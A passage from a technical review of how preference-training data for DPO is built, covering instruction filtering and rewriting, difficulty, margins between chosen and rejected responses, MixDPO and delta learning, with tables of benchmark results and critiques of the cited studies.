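The high-variance half also did best in all four cases on Arena-Hard, beating the random half by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Several of these differences are small, but they all favor the high-variance half.

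Guo and colleagues support this with a proof that the DPO gradient for an instruction is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This is reasonable because if no response is better than another, the pairs push the model in arbitrary directions and their effects tend to cancel.

For ordinary preference data, the proof is less convincing than the experiments. It calculates the variance from the model's own implicit rewards, which are all zero before the first update. The bound would then be zero too, and the model could never start learning. In practice it does start, because the labels come from an outside annotator. A second version of the bound covers this case by adding an error term for the disagreement between the implicit rewards and the reward model. But early in training, that term could easily be much larger than the preference variance, which never exceeds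 0.25.

Some of the conflict with *AIR* probably arises because the two measures treat large differences differently. Reward differences of 3 and 6 give preference probabilities of 0.95 and 0.998, so they add almost the same amount to the preference variance (0.20 and 0.25). In *AIR*, doubling a score difference quadruples its contribution to the variance. High preference variance therefore means that most pairs have a clear winner, while high score variance means that some responses are far worse than others.

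Ties may also matter. Guo and colleagues took all their responses from one model, so many pairs in their low-variance half may have been almost equal in quality, which would make their labels nearly arbitrary. The whole-number scores in *AIR* would have turned many such pairs into ties, which dropped out. Both results would make sense if the most useful instructions produce differences large enough to label reliably but not so large that the better response is obvious. Neither team tested this by training on the same instructions with both measures.

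### Rewriting weak instructions

A developer can also repair an instruction instead of dropping it. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) first checked whether poor instructions limit the quality of the responses. A judge model rated 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions from 1 to 5 for clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and format consistency. They split the instructions into three groups by average rating, had Llama-3-8B answer each instruction repeatedly, and scored the answers with a reward model.

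The highest score among $N$ responses (best-of-N) approximates the best answer a model is likely to give, and the lowest (worst-of-N) approximates the worst. With 16 responses, the highest score averaged 0.150 for highly rated instructions and 0.128 for poorly rated ones, while the lowest averaged 0.092 and 0.063. Both scores were lower for poorly rated instructions, but the lowest score dropped more, so the gap between them was slightly wider (0.065 compared with 0.058). This fits the idea in *AIR* that vague requests increase the spread, although the poorly rated instructions may also have been harder or about different topics.

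Lee and colleagues then used the following procedure to refine 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions:

1. The model to be trained writes two responses, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores them.
2. If the lower score is under 0.13, GPT-4o rates the instruction on the seven criteria and gives a short reason for each rating.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the instruction using this feedback, with orders to preserve its intent.
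4. The model writes two new responses, and the process repeats until both score at least 0.13 or GPT-4o has rewritten the instruction three times.

The better response in the final pair becomes the chosen response. One original instruction asked how long the needle inside the monkey's ear was. The model answered 2 cm in one response and 2.5 cm in the other, and there was no way to tell which was right. The refined instruction asked how long the needles that vets use on monkeys' ears typically are, and what they are used for.

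Refinement raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 11.90 to 18.78 with DPO, and from 15.90 to 20.30 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Mistral-7B gained only 1.7 points with DPO and 0.6 with SimPO.

The headline gain of 6.9 points is also larger than the gains in three other DPO experiments with Llama-3-8B, which changed the rewriter or the reward model:

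| Version of the experiment | Original instructions | Refined instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 11.90 | 18.78 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B does the rewriting | 17.59 | 19.00 | 1.4 |
| Another reward model selects instructions and labels pairs | 16.56 | 17.20 | 0.6 |
| Another reward model only labels pairs | 11.71 | 13.86 | 2.2 |

In the second row, the model trained on original instructions scored 17.59, which is 5.7 points higher than in the main experiment, even though Lee and colleagues describe the setup as the same apart from the rewriter. That is close to the 18.78 that refinement achieved in the main experiment. Refinement helped every time, but a weak baseline may account for much of the gain in the main experiment.

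Lee and colleagues also tested refinement in online training, where the model repeatedly writes new responses and learns from them. GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once before each round, and the researchers compared three ways of labelling the responses. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rates had risen by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. In one case, the ordinary win rate rose by 7.1 points but the length-controlled rate by 0.4, so most of that gain seems to come from longer answers. The MT-Bench win rate rose with two of the labelling methods and stayed the same with the third. On Evol-Instruct, a benchmark of more complex requests, the win rate rose with one method, fell with another and stayed the same with the third.

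Some of the losses were on tasks with a strict output format. When a prompt asked for the people, organisations and locations in a news article as a JSON dictionary, the model trained on original instructions complied. The model trained on refined instructions first wrote a list of its own, which included "skilled workforce" and "job opportunities".

### What else rewriting changes

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B, so its rewriting might help even without the detailed feedback. To test this, Lee and colleagues had it rewrite every instruction once, with or without the seven ratings and their explanations. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on instructions rewritten with feedback scored 19.54 and the one trained on instructions rewritten without it scored 16.23, compared with 11.90 for the original instructions. By this measure, rewriting without feedback accounts for 4.3 of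 the 7.6 points gained.

However, the version without feedback used the same guidance as the full version, and the refinement prompt calls for a clear, specific and complete instruction. GPT-4o could therefore probably still identify what to improve without feedback on each request. Generic paraphrasing, which lacks this guidance, scored only 9.75. The gain seems to depend on making the request clearer, not just rewording it.

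The rewriting may also have changed what some instructions asked for. Lee and colleagues had three people compare each of 60 refined instructions with the original, and report that 88.4% preserved the core task. This figure combines the 66.7% that kept the same intent and the 21.7% with a minor shift, such as a new constraint or output format. Another 8.3% had a major shift, and the annotators did not agree on the rest. With a sample of 60, the true share that preserved the core task could plausibly be from about 78% to 94%.

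A rewrite can also make the task easier. Lee and colleagues argue against this using a score called Instruction-Following Difficulty, which compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without seeing the instruction. The score rose slightly after refinement, from 0.64 to 0.68, which suggests that the instructions became harder. But the average reward of the weaker response also rose, from 0.100 to 0.114, and other researchers take higher rewards as a sign of easier instructions. Since the procedure keeps rewriting until the rewards are high enough, it may tend to produce requests that the model already handles well.

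It is also unclear how many instructions GPT-4o rewrote in the main experiment. Lee and colleagues say that the 0.13 threshold marks about the top 30% of initial scores, but they say elsewhere that it leads them to refine about 30% of instructions. If only 30% of responses reached the threshold, at least 70% of instructions would have needed refinement.

Cost is unlikely to be a problem at this scale. The feedback and rewriting cost about $0.0026 per instruction, or roughly $83 for one pass over all 32,000.

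### Repairing or removing instructions

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, remove weak instructions instead. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), assumes that a poor instruction leads to poor and highly variable responses. It keeps an instruction if its pair meets three conditions:

- The rejected response has a high enough reward.
- The rejected response is long enough.
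- The difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses is small enough.

The researchers started with about 190,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that includes nonsensical text and messages without a clear question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each request 64 times, and its best and worst answers formed the pair. The researchers set the thresholds by training on data filtered at different cut-offs, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

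RIP improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4 points, the Arena-Hard score by 8.7 and the WildBench score by 9.9 compared with training on unfiltered WildChat data. Yu and colleagues also report that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct improved from 67.5 to 82.9 on Arena-Hard, but 67.5 is its score before any of this training, so the gain combines the effects of the filter and of preference training itself.

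RIP has the same problem as the variance filter, since two of its conditions also select pairs with better rejected responses and smaller margins. The gains show that the filtered pairs were more useful, but not how much of the improvement came from better instructions.

Yu and colleagues also had the 8B model generate 20,000 new instructions, using the filtered ones as examples, and then filtered the new ones. Training on the new instructions that remained raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.8 to 60.2, but lowered Arena-Hard from 43.1 to 42.1 and WildBench from 45.6 to 42.5.

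RIP did poorly when Lee and colleagues compared it with refinement. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B with DPO:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, all kept | 11.90 |
| Original instructions, filtered by reward | 9.00 |
| Original instructions, filtered by RIP | 8.63 |
| Refined instructions, all kept | 18.78 |
| Refined instructions, filtered by reward | 10.09 |

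Lee and colleagues don't report how many pairs remained after RIP or reward filtering, so the datasets may not have been equal in size. With fewer pairs and the same number of passes through the data, the model would also get fewer updates. The last row suggests that this matters a great deal. Filtering reduced the win rate on refined instructions by 8.7 points, even though the remaining instructions had already been refined. The loss may therefore be due more to less training than to the quality of the instructions.

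Conditions were also less favourable for RIP. UltraFeedback is a curated dataset, so there is less to gain from removing instructions than with raw WildChat conversations. The refinement procedure also generates only two responses per instruction, and the worse of two might still be good, whereas the worst of 64 shows how badly a model can misread a request.

The comparison shows that discarding data can hurt a model's performance when the dataset is small and fairly clean. To test whether repair is better than removal, researchers would need to train on equal numbers of filtered, refined and randomly chosen instructions from the same pool.

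### Difficult instructions

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured difficulty by having the model answer each UltraFeedback instruction ten times and averaging the reward model's scores. A lower average meant a harder instruction. They then trained on the hardest quarter of the instructions, or on an equal number drawn at random from the other three quarters. For each instruction, they paired the best and worst of five responses from the starting model.

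| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier instructions, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Hard instructions still improved every model, but easier ones helped the first two more. For the Tülu model, the three runs with easier instructions ranged from 28.2 to 30.8, and this variation is smaller than the gap between them and the run with hard instructions. Dropping the hardest quarter of the full dataset also improved the Tülu and Mistral models slightly.

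Xiao and colleagues suggest that more capable models cope better with hard instructions, because the difference almost disappears for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But this model has the same size and base model as the Tülu model and differs in its later training, so the result may reflect the stage of training more than capability in general.

Three attempts to make better use of the hard instructions didn't help: training on instructions in order from easy to hard, picking the chosen response from 20 samples, and taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. Training on only the easiest 30% of instructions improved the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

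Average reward is a questionable measure of difficulty, though. Reward models usually learn only from comparisons within an instruction, so their scores for different instructions may not be on the same scale. A low average could also reflect the topic, or an unclear request like the one about the monkey. As a check, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 instructions, and its ratings put them in the same quarter as average reward did more than 85% of the time. This agreement makes the measure more credible, but some of the "hard" instructions may still just have been badly written.

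Kim and colleagues' *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, from December 2024, had already found filtering by difficulty important, according to He and colleagues. The newer results suggest that developers should choose the difficulty level to suit the model they are training. Those results come from a benchmark of general requests, so they aren't a good reason to remove hard maths or coding problems from a dataset meant to improve those skills.

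### Coverage of topics

There is much less evidence on coverage. Yu and colleagues compared RIP with a filter based on InsTag, a method that labels the topics and intentions in each instruction. The filter added instructions one at a time and skipped any whose labels were already in the dataset. It improved on unfiltered data only marginally, as did the other alternatives to RIP. But removing repetition is different from adding new topics, and a dataset as large as WildChat may already have had enough variety. Experiments by Ivison and colleagues suggest that new topics help mainly when they match what the developer wants to improve, since adding maths and code instructions to PPO training did little for general performance.

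Filters meant to improve quality can also change the mix of topics. If some models solve a maths problem and others don't, their responses might score 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2, a variance of 11.8. Their responses to a casual request for advice might all score 7 or 8. A filter that keeps low-variance instructions would keep the request for advice and drop the maths problem, even though the problem is clear and its labels are likely to be reliable. This might be why the filter in *AIR* barely changed the scores on Eurus and LiveBench. *AIR* doesn't report which topics the filter removed.

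A filter that keeps prompts with low preference variance would also tend to remove requests where safety matters. Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a high-variance prompt, because some responses comply and others refuse. Yu and colleagues found that RIP removes unsafe requests too.

Rewriting can have a similar effect. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew. GPT-4o rewrote this to ask how to use a knife safely, so the model never had to explain why the original idea was bad. A developer who wants to keep these cases could filter within each topic instead of across the whole dataset, and leave requests unrewritten if a good response should question or refuse them.

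## How good the two responses are and how far apart

After selecting the instructions and scoring the responses, a developer has to decide which two responses to put in each pair. The absolute quality of the responses and the margin between their scores can vary separately. A pair scored 9 and 7 has the same margin as a pair scored 3 and 1, but its preferred answer is excellent rather than poor. A pair scored 9 and 3 has a preferred answer of the same quality as the first pair, but three times the margin.

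The DPO loss ignores the scores, so if the model learns more from one of these pairs than from another, the reason must be in the text of the responses.

### The optimum of the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues worked out which model would minimise the DPO loss for a given mix of responses. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen response to instruction $x$ is $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. The loss is lowest when

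$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

There is a short way to see why. Take two responses, A and B. A pair with A chosen and B rejected turns up with probability $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and the reverse pair with probability $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. When A and B meet, the odds that A is the chosen one are therefore

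$$\frac{\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)}{\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)}$$

The loss is lowest when the difference between the two implicit rewards equals the logarithm of these odds. Every pair meets this condition if each response's implicit reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Solving for the model's probabilities then gives the formula.

Suppose an instruction has only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$:

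| Response | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Times reference | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Each value in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products, 1.75. B is as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, but its probability still falls from 0.5 to 0.29 because A's share of the total grows.

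With the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power and gives A more than 99.999% of the probability. Training for one or two passes through the data normally stops far short of that, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its endpoint.

The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which isn't true of real datasets. An annotator picks the winner from a particular set of candidates, so which response wins depends on the others in the set. With independent draws from the table, 21% of pairs would contain the same response twice, and C would beat A in 1% of pairs. An annotator who consistently ranks A above B and B above C would never produce either kind of pair. With such an annotator, the loss has no finite minimum, because it keeps falling as the model widens the gap between A and the others.

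### Does the formula favour the chosen response?

Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than that of the rejected ones. This isn't obvious, since doubling a response's share of the chosen responses has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected ones. They argue that it often makes little difference which bad responses a dataset rejects.

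If C is split into two bad responses, C1 and C2, that share its reference, chosen and rejected probabilities equally, each has a rejected probability of 0.3 and A's optimal probability is still 0.69. If C1 and C2 instead have rejected probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, A's optimal probability is 0.67. Rejecting good responses more often has a much larger effect. If the rejected probabilities for the original A, B and C were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A's optimal probability would drop to 0.41 and B would become the most likely response.

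Pan and colleagues also argue that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can be. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model writes the rejected responses, the optimum is exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. But in the three-response example, A makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 69% of the optimum, so the trained model would be better on average than its chosen data. A smaller $\beta$ increases the difference. The quality of the chosen responses is therefore not a strict limit, which is consistent with Geng and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from pairs of weak responses.

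### Responses that are not in the data

According to a related theorem from Pan and colleagues, a step of DPO training doesn't change the probability of an excellent response that isn't in the dataset. If this were literally true, a model could learn nothing from a preference dataset about any response outside it.

The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio without affecting the others. This isn't true of language models, for two reasons. The first is that probabilities must add up to one. In the earlier example, suppose the data contains only A and C, and a step multiplies A's probability by 1.105 and C's by 0.905. The three probabilities then sum to 0.992, so rescaling them raises B from 0.500 to 0.504 even though B was never in the data.

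The other reason is that all responses share the same parameters. After a small step on one pair, the change in the log-probability of any response $y$ is approximately

$$\alpha\beta w\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the pair's weight. This is zero only if the gradient for $y$ happens to be at right angles to the difference between the other two. A response that resembles the chosen one will usually become more likely as well.

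Benchmark results also rule out the literal reading. Pan and colleagues' own models improved considerably on AlpacaEval 2, whose instructions are not in the training data, apart from any accidental overlap.

DPO can make the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this known problem, called likelihood displacement. The lost probability moves to responses outside the pair, and the loss function doesn't determine whether those are good.

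A weaker version of the theorem seems right: the data gives no direct evidence about responses it doesn't include, so the model has to generalise from those it does. This is a good reason to include some excellent responses.

For responses that do appear in the data, Pan and colleagues show, under the same simplifications, that training makes a response more likely if it wins more often than the model's implicit rewards predict. Before the first update, those rewards predict a 50% chance of winning each comparison. So a response that scored 7 would become more likely if its opponents scored 5, and less likely if they scored 9.

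### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues tested their predictions on the same starting model as *AIR*. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback instructions, scored them with the Skywork reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then fixed one response in each pair and varied the other. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7:

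| Chosen | Rejected | Mean score of chosen | Mean margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 |

Raising the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points to the win rate. With the best response as the chosen one, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by only 2.9 points, although its mean score varied more (5.32 versus 3.97 for the chosen response).

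Some of the 10.7 points could come from the margin, which roughly doubled as the chosen response improved. The fifth row helps separate the two effects because its margin is close to the first row's, but both of its responses are better. It scores 8.7 points higher than the first row. Replacing its low response with the worst one widens the margin and adds the other 2.0 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from response quality.

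The pattern was similar on a smaller set of 4,603 instructions from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. Improving the chosen responses raised the win rate from 15.2 to 20.9, while it stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when the rejected responses changed. Training on low-quality chosen responses also lowered the IFEval score, from the starting model's 74.3 to 66.5. With the best chosen responses, it fell only to between 71.4 and 72.7.

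As the chosen response gets better, scores improve steadily on AlpacaEval 2 but less regularly on other benchmarks, although Pan and colleagues describe the improvement as steady on all of them. On UltraFeedback, scores on GSM8K, a maths test, were 79.3, 78.6, 79.5 and 80.4 as the chosen response rose from low to best. TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, improved more clearly, from 56.1 to 62.2. The benefit is largest in conversation and truthfulness, and small for maths.

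### Isolating the margin

In their first comparison of wide and narrow margins, Pan and colleagues held the quality of the chosen responses only roughly constant, which exaggerated the benefit of a wide margin.

Their counterfactual datasets avoid this problem. The replacement responses came from the other datasets, which makes it possible to arrange five of the results so that each row differs from the one above it in only one response:

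| Mean score of chosen | Mean score of rejected | Win rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 33.0 | |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 31.6 | Better rejected response: −1.4 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 28.4 | Worse chosen response: −3.2 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 29.2 | Worse rejected response: +0.8 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 21.3 | Worse chosen response: −7.9 |

A wider margin adds only 0.8 to 1.4 points here, while a win rate near 30% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging three training runs doesn't remove the part of this error that comes from the choice of instructions. The margin's effect could therefore be close to zero, but the effect of the chosen response is much too large to be chance.

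The third row is odd because the win rate fell by 3.2 points even though the chosen response's mean score fell by only 0.58. Something besides the average score probably changed, such as which models wrote the responses. A reward model's score doesn't capture everything that makes a response useful for training.

### Margins and scores in *AIR*

On their judge's scale of 0 to 9, He and colleagues compared pairs with margins of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. Margins of 2 or 3 gave the best results. These are their leads over the other two groups:

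| Benchmark | Lead over margins of 1 | Lead over margins of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 1.29 | 5.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 3.35 | 7.42 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.2 | 11.8 |

Wide margins lower scores much more than narrow ones, which barely lower them on Arena-Hard. He et al. suggest that pairs with narrow margins have more labelling noise, while pairs with wide margins make the task so easy that the model overfits.

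*AIR* then divided pairs by the chosen response's score, keeping the distribution of margins the same across groups. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, with gaps of 9.22 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 on Arena-Hard. This is the biggest effect in the paper, apart from those of some deliberately lopsided mixtures of response sources.

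Because the margins are matched, pairs with a higher-scoring chosen response also have a higher-scoring rejected one. The experiment in effect compares pairs like 8 and 6 with pairs like 6 and 4, so it shows that higher-scoring pairs work better, but not whether the chosen or the rejected response causes the improvement. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it is mostly the chosen one. The high-scoring pairs may also come from easier or clearer instructions, which models answer better.

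### Picking the rejected response from many samples

*Finding the Sweet Spot*, by Xiao and colleagues, examines how bad the rejected response should be when a developer can sample as many responses as they like. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. With this method, increasing the number of samples per instruction from 5 to 200 didn't reliably improve the trained model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

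Across the grid of 21 datasets, training worked best when the chosen response was either the highest-scoring one or one near $\mu + 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean score for the instruction and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The best position for the rejected response was near $\mu - 2\sigma$, well below the middle of the distribution but above the minimum. With the chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18 on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than with the maximum as chosen and the minimum as rejected.

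Pairing the maximum with the minimum gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which fits the idea that very easy pairs lead to overfitting. When the maximum was paired with $\mu + 2\sigma$, the loss hardly fell, so the model apparently couldn't learn to tell the two apart. Positions three or four standard deviations from the mean gave results similar to the maximum and minimum. Repeating the experiment with 400 samples led to the same conclusions.

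For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the lowest-scoring of 5 random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. They consider the lowest of 5 a good substitute for $\mu - 2\sigma$, the position that did best. But if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, which makes it a noticeably better response than one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. The lowest of 200 is about $2.7\sigma$ below. The recommended rule still worked, and performance rose up to a point as the number of samples grew, so the exact position may not be critical.

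One result limits how far Pan and colleagues' conclusion applies. When Xiao and colleagues kept the chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ but moved the rejected one from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu + \sigma$, the win rate fell from 48.18 to 34.63. Changing only the rejected response therefore lowered the win rate by 13.6 points, nearly five times the largest effect in Pan and colleagues' comparison of rejected tiers.

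The difference probably depends on whether the two responses are clearly distinguishable. Two good answers from the same model can be almost the same, and their order may then be largely arbitrary. Pan and colleagues' narrowest margin in the tier experiment averaged 2.29. If we treat Skywork's scores as Bradley-Terry rewards, that margin means about a 91% chance that the chosen response is preferred. Pan and colleagues say that DPO has little to learn from if the chosen and rejected responses are too similar, and that making the rejected response worse has limited value once the two differ enough.

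### Why wide margins hurt in one study and helped in another

*AIR* found a penalty of 5.42 points for wide margins, while Pan and colleagues found a small benefit. Several differences between the studies could explain this apparent conflict.

The first possible explanation is that the two studies measure margins on different scales. A margin of 4 on a judge's ten-point scale isn't the same as a margin of 4 between reward-model scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Pan and colleagues' average margins of 1.34 and 3.54 correspond to preference probabilities of 79% and 97%. Widening the margin over this range mostly makes the labels more reliable. Moving from a margin of 1 to 2 or 3 in *AIR* probably has the same benefit, and both studies find a small gain from these increases.

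Among pairs with wide margins, *AIR* seems to include more extreme cases than Pan and colleagues did. A typical response in *AIR* scored 6 or 7, so it can only be in a pair with a margin of 4 or more if the other response scored 3 or less, which usually means that something went badly wrong. Pan and colleagues used the worst of five responses for every instruction, even when that response was decent. The worst of five is also well short of the extreme that did harm in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. These results would be consistent if a wider margin helped up to a point and hurt beyond it.

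The annotator is harder to rule out as an explanation. Moderate margins also did best with the second judge in *AIR*, so the result doesn't depend on one judge model. But He and colleagues didn't repeat the margin experiment with a reward model, and Pan and colleagues didn't repeat theirs with a judge. The two kinds of annotator can rank responses differently, as Pan and colleagues found for 10,000 instructions in a version of UltraFeedback, where the Skywork reward model and a judge model disagreed.

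Worse chosen responses in the wide-margin pairs could also explain some of the penalty, because He and colleagues don't report matching the chosen responses' scores across the three margin groups. Quality is unlikely to explain all of it. Moving from chosen scores of 8 or more to scores of 6 or less lowered performance by 9.35 points. The chosen responses in the wide-margin group would have to be worse by more than half that difference in quality to produce a penalty of 5.42 points, and a wide margin doesn't require such a drop.

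The instructions are a more plausible cause. Pan and colleagues used the same instructions whichever response they swapped, but *AIR* selected pairs by margin, so its wide-margin pairs had to come from instructions on which at least one model failed. The results on score variance suggest that many of these instructions may have been vague, or that the models answering them may have differed too much. Weak models such as Phi-3-mini would also supply many of the rejected responses, and the trained model could learn to recognise their style rather than what makes an answer good.

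It seems likely that *AIR* measured the effect of using pairs that happen to have wide margins, while Pan and colleagues measured the effect of widening the margin of a given pair. A direct test would keep each instruction and its chosen response, and swap in rejected responses with judge scores 1, 3 and 5 points below that of the chosen response.

### Training differently on narrow margins

Most researchers treat pairs with narrow margins as noise and remove them. Pang and colleagues agree that these pairs are bad for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by margin, trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that performance fell as the margin narrowed. (They didn't match the quality of the chosen responses, so this has the same weakness as Pan and colleagues' first comparison.)

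But a narrow margin doesn't mean that the chosen response is bad. If two responses score 9 and 8.75, the order is doubtful, but both are good examples to imitate. Pang and colleagues therefore use a different loss for these pairs in a method called MixDPO:

1. Sort the pairs from the widest margin to the narrowest.
2. Train with DPO on the pairs whose margin is at least 0.5.
3. Train on the remaining 7,387 pairs with SFT, using only the chosen response.

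SFT doesn't lower the probability of a rejected response, so it avoids the displacement that DPO can cause when two responses are similar. On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO improved Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 9.37 with DPO to 14.42, and Mistral-7B's from 5.14 to 7.67. (The judge was GPT-4.1, so these figures aren't comparable with those from other studies.) With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gain was about 10 points.

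The evidence is less consistent on Arena-Hard, where Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 20.4 to 16.6. The method is also very sensitive to which pairs get the SFT loss, as these results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 show:

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| MixDPO, threshold of 0.5 | 14.42 | 36.65 |
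| MixDPO, threshold of 1 | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| MixDPO, threshold of 1.5 | 3.80 | 2.61 |
| MixDPO, two groups of pairs swapped | 8.72 | 30.31 |
| MixDPO, margins from a reward model | 7.05 | 27.95 |

To imitate errors in the scores, Pang and colleagues swapped the narrowest tenth of the pairs with the next-narrowest tenth. This small change eliminated the improvement over DPO in length-controlled win rate. Part of the original gain could also come from the training setup, because Pang and colleagues trained the MixDPO model themselves and tried several learning rates, but used a DPO model released by other researchers. They also report that, after the same DPO stage, SFT on the narrow pairs worked better than discarding them, which is better evidence that those pairs are useful.

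Pang and colleagues also tested whether absolute quality matters when the two responses in a pair score equally. They trained models with DPO on either 2,000 pairs of high-scoring responses or 2,000 pairs of low-scoring ones. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave slightly worse results with Llama-3-8B (2.68 against 2.88) and slightly better results with Mistral-7B (4.20 against 3.27). They conclude that absolute quality matters much less than the difference in scores.

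This is consistent with the large effects of quality in *AIR* and in Pan and colleagues' experiments. If two responses have the same score, the choice of winner is close to arbitrary, and the chosen and rejected responses have roughly the same distribution. The ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula is then about 1 for every response, so the optimum is the reference model, however good the responses are. DPO can benefit from a high-quality chosen response only if the rejected one is reliably worse, whereas SFT can use the same response without a comparison.

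## Learning from pairs of weak responses

DPO needs a chosen response that is reliably better than the rejected one, but Geng and colleagues proposed that this response need not be good in itself. They call the difference in quality between the two responses the delta, and their delta learning hypothesis holds that some pairs meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the starting model can already write, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best does nothing.
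2. Preference training on the pair still improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs occur naturally, so it is consistent with the experiments in which a difference in quality wasn't useful.

### Imitating weak responses and comparing them

Geng and colleagues first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model whose Chatbot Arena rating was near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, using either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs. These are averages over eight benchmarks:

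| Starting model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The SFT models learned to write like the weaker models that produced their training responses. For the 8B model, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.9 to 8.9 and IFEval from 78.2 to 59.9. Using the same chosen responses in DPO instead raised the scores to 26.3 and 81.1. The average gain from DPO is small, but the difference between DPO and SFT is far too large to be noise.

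In the label-reversal experiment, DPO taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to a 3B model's, which raised its average score across eight benchmarks by 0.4 points. The chosen responses matched the model's ability because it had written them itself, and SFT on them lowered its average by 1.2 points. With DPO, scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, although IFEval accounted for about half of the net gain.

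### Extrapolation and overshoot

A third experiment replaced quality with the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
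| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

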